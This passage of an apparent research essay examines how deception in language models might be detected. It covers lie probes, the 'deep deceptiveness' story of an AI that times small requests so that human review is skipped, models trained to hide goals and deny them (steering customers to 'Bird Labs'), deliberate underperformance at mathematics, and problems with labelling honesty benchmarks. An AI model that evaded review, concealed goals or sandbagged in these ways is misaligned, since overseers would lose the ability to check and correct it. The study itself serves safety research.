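The post recommends studying the capabilities that strategic deception probably requires, such as modelling the world, oneself and the user, pursuing a goal over a long time, and hiding one's reasoning. Researchers can't safely wait for many examples of real scheming, but some of these capabilities show up in everyday use. For instance, language models can already infer a user's age, gender and education from text. If a capability has no simple counterpart in the network, researchers could still train a classifier to recognise when the model is using it.

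Looking for the ingredients of deception is a sensible way to start, but honest work uses them too. A tutor has to work out what a student wrongly believes, and so does a model that exploits the mistake. A detector that responded to user modelling alone would go off constantly, so researchers would still have to work out which combinations of ingredients indicate deception.

Another suggestion in the comments was to look for lies. If beliefs such as "Paris is the capital of France" correspond to something simple inside a model, researchers could flag every case in which the model believes one thing and says another. One author doubted that this would extend from stored facts to judgements the model has to work out on the spot, such as "this safeguard is adequate". He also pointed out that a model might say whatever the listener wants to hear, whether or not it is true. Williams and colleagues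 add that people can deceive without saying anything false, by leaving something out or making a feint in sport. A lie detector could therefore be very useful but still miss some strategic deception.

### Harmless skills in combination

An argument known on AI safety forums as "deep deceptiveness" casts doubt on the search for deceptive parts inside a network. It holds that a capable AI could deceive people without having any deceptive part, because it is good at finding ways to reach its goal and deceiving people would be one of them.

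A deliberately fanciful story illustrates the argument. An AI designs biology experiments for a laboratory, and its developers have trained it so that any thought leading towards deception shuts down. Long batches of instructions cause delays because people review them. The AI can't think about evading the reviewers, but it notices the delays. It then uses a general problem-solving skill, restating the problem as an abstract network of points and connections and searching for a route to the goal. The search produces a plan to send a dozen small requests, wait for a particular weekday, and then send the long batch. The plan avoids careful review, and the training doesn't block it because the AI never learned to recognise deception in this abstract form. The developers can't simply train the skill away, because the AI needs it for legitimate work.

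Claude 3.5 Haiku provides a small real example of harmless parts combining in this way. When it worked backwards from a user's hint to a false value for a cosine, the main features it used would all have been harmless in an ordinary division. Lindsey and colleagues recognised the dishonesty from how those features were connected.

Deep deceptiveness is therefore most threatening to detectors that look for a suspicious component, and less so to methods that track what the model represents about its audience. In the story, the abstract network includes the reviewers and how carefully each tends to check. A method that could read this information would show that the plan depends on who is likely to look. But the method would have to recognise the information in an unfamiliar form, and a probe trained on ordinary conversations might fail to do so.

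In another version of the story, the AI might know only that replies come faster on Fridays. It would then have no representation of the reviewers' beliefs for researchers to find. It also wouldn't be strategically deceiving anyone, because it wouldn't be trying to cause a false belief. But the developers would still lose their chance to review the instructions, so they would need to monitor whether reviews happen, whatever the AI was thinking.

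People who make this argument see two ways to prevent the failure. Developers could build an AI with goals that deception really wouldn't serve, or understand its thinking well enough to notice when harmless skills begin to combine into deception. The story shows that such a failure is conceivable, but not how likely it is.

### What makes a reply a lie?

A detector may work without a theory of how intentions relate to algorithms. A co-author accepted this in the comments on *A problem to solve before building a deception detector*, and said that the post had possibly been a bit overconfident. But researchers still have to test the detector on examples labelled as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers currently lack suitable examples, because labelling a reply as strategic deception requires knowing what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve.

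Researchers can usually guess an animal's goal, such as food or safety, and infer its beliefs from its actions. They are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs of a language model. A chatbot also does little except talk, so there may be no action to compare with its words.

Behaviour can mislead without being strategic. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent believes, and would play differently against someone who couldn't be fooled. It can be hard to tell which a model resembles. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured groups more critically, which the monitor didn't penalise. It may have been concealing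 its reasons, or it may only have picked up a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely, but say it would take further investigation to tell.

Models rarely lie spontaneously, so researchers often put them in a fictional situation. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks about a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a novel. MASK's procedure would label this reply dishonest. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to have written prompts like these, it very often guessed an AI researcher or engineer, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications.

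Instructions can also produce answers that only look like lies. In an early version of another test, the prompt contained a multiple-choice question about viruses. It included the information that the correct answer would help the user build a bioweapon and a wrong one would make the project fail, along with an instruction to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan, which would be an odd thing to admit if it was trying to fool the user. It may have been looking for a way to refuse while still giving a letter, although it is also possible that it was trying to deceive the user and wasn't capable enough to avoid revealing it.

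A prompt may even change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini to pretend to be Qwen, another company's model, it returned to its usual identity as soon as they told it to stop role-playing. But when they simply stated that it was Qwen, it was very difficult to convince otherwise. A researcher might label its claim to be Qwen a lie because it calls itself Gemini in other conversations, but Smith and colleagues think it is better to say that the prompt changed the model's belief.

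Mistakes like these can make a bad detector look better than a good one. Suppose a test contains 100 honest replies and 100 supposed lies, but the model believed 20 of the supposed lies. A perfect lie detector would flag only the other 80, for a balanced accuracy of 0.90. A detector that responded only to whether the prompt encouraged lying would score 1.0.

### Models that researchers train to lie

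Training a model to say something false doesn't solve the labelling problem, because the model is lying only if it still believes otherwise. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might produce the sentence as a reflex. *Did you lie?* surveyed seven families of models that were supposed to be lying and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

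They then trained 13 models of their own and kept only the replies where the written reasoning showed the hidden belief. One of these models secretly assumed that the user was a woman. It used the feminine forms "allée" and "contente" when translating the user's sentence into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The translation is better evidence of a belief than a probe's reading. Williams and colleagues explain that some philosophers count information as a belief only if the system uses it to guide appropriate behaviour.

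Two kinds of probe had median balanced accuracies of 0.85 and 0.81 on lies that came from prompting, and these fell to 0.52 and 0.65 on these models. A judge that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but this comparison favoured it, because the researchers had selected replies whose reasoning revealed what the model believed. They acknowledge that testing is circular, because showing that a model is lying requires detecting what it really believes. Researchers can therefore build tests only from lies that are detectable in at least some setting, and an auditor would worry most about the lies this leaves out.

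*Telling FIBS* reports better results with a simpler target. The researchers ignored intentions and tried to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false. They accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something. The conversation may clearly establish it, the model may say it once they remove the pressure to lie, or the model may have needed to learn it to do well in training.

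In their most striking test, two models with different hidden goals both denied having a goal that only one of them had, so only that model was lying. A probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995, even though nothing in the text distinguished them. This is good evidence that the difference corresponded to something definite inside these models. However, the probe may have detected something other than the lie itself, because the researchers had trained only one of the models to make this particular denial.

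The probes scored above 0.90 on five of eight models with hidden goals. Seven of the eight models came from *Did you lie?*, so the earlier probes probably did badly at least partly because they were weaker, not because there was nothing to find. On average, the probes worked about as well as asking the model whether it had answered truthfully and comparing how likely it was to admit or deny a lie.

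The probe's failures are harder to interpret. The researchers trained one model to steer business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and to deny doing so, but to treat users of the free service normally. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers and wrongly flagged 2% of honest ones. When the model denied the same goal to free users, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. The researchers suggest that the model plays a different role with free users and, in that role, doesn't believe it has the goal.

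They may be right, but a probe that had stopped working would give the same result. They had a similar problem with a model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose, on which the probe scored only 0.63. The score rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, which fits their view that the model hadn't been aware of it before. In either case, an auditor who questioned the model in the wrong situation could conclude that it had no hidden goal.

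Smith and colleagues propose a test for deception detectors that doesn't require labelling each statement as deceptive or not. Two equally good players compete at a game that rewards lying, and only one can use the detector. If that player wins well over half the time, the detector is providing useful information. It might have learned only clues specific to that game, so researchers would need to try it on related games too.

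### Would a clean circuit for addition have helped?

Even if language models used perfect column addition, with one variable for each digit and each carry, the difficulties with role-play, belief and intention would remain. Researchers can check a supposed carry variable because nobody disputes that 36 + 59 involves a carry, but they have no such agreed answer about whether Gemini was trying to deceive the President.

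An auditor who found a perfectly clean circuit for withholding information might still not know what to do about it. Williams and colleagues imagine three such circuits. One hides from regulators that the model can write malware, another withholds public figures' home addresses, and a third declines to diagnose a user with chest pain and sends them to emergency care. All three conceal something the model knows, but only the first is a good candidate for removal. They differ in what the concealment is for, and an auditor can't determine that from how clean the circuit is. Messy arithmetic is therefore not the main reason to be pessimistic about detecting deception.

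Someone could reply that the arithmetic findings still make a simple mapping less likely. A sum is a precisely defined concept, yet models calculate it through thousands of small, overlapping contributions. An intention to mislead is much vaguer and can take many more forms, so it would be surprising if a model learned a separate variable for it. Smith and colleagues also expect the simpler, more reflexive kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms with little in common.

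This reply is partly convincing, but a scattered process can produce a definite result, such as the sum that Feucht and colleagues moved from one prompt to another. However, a model must combine its votes when it adds because it has to output one number, while nothing obviously forces it to combine all the reasons for a misleading reply. The arithmetic findings are therefore a modest reason to expect several overlapping representations of deception, and a much weaker reason to expect none.

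Researchers could investigate this by finding a variable that drives one kind of deception and testing whether changing it also affects the others. But they would first need reliably labeled examples of each kind.
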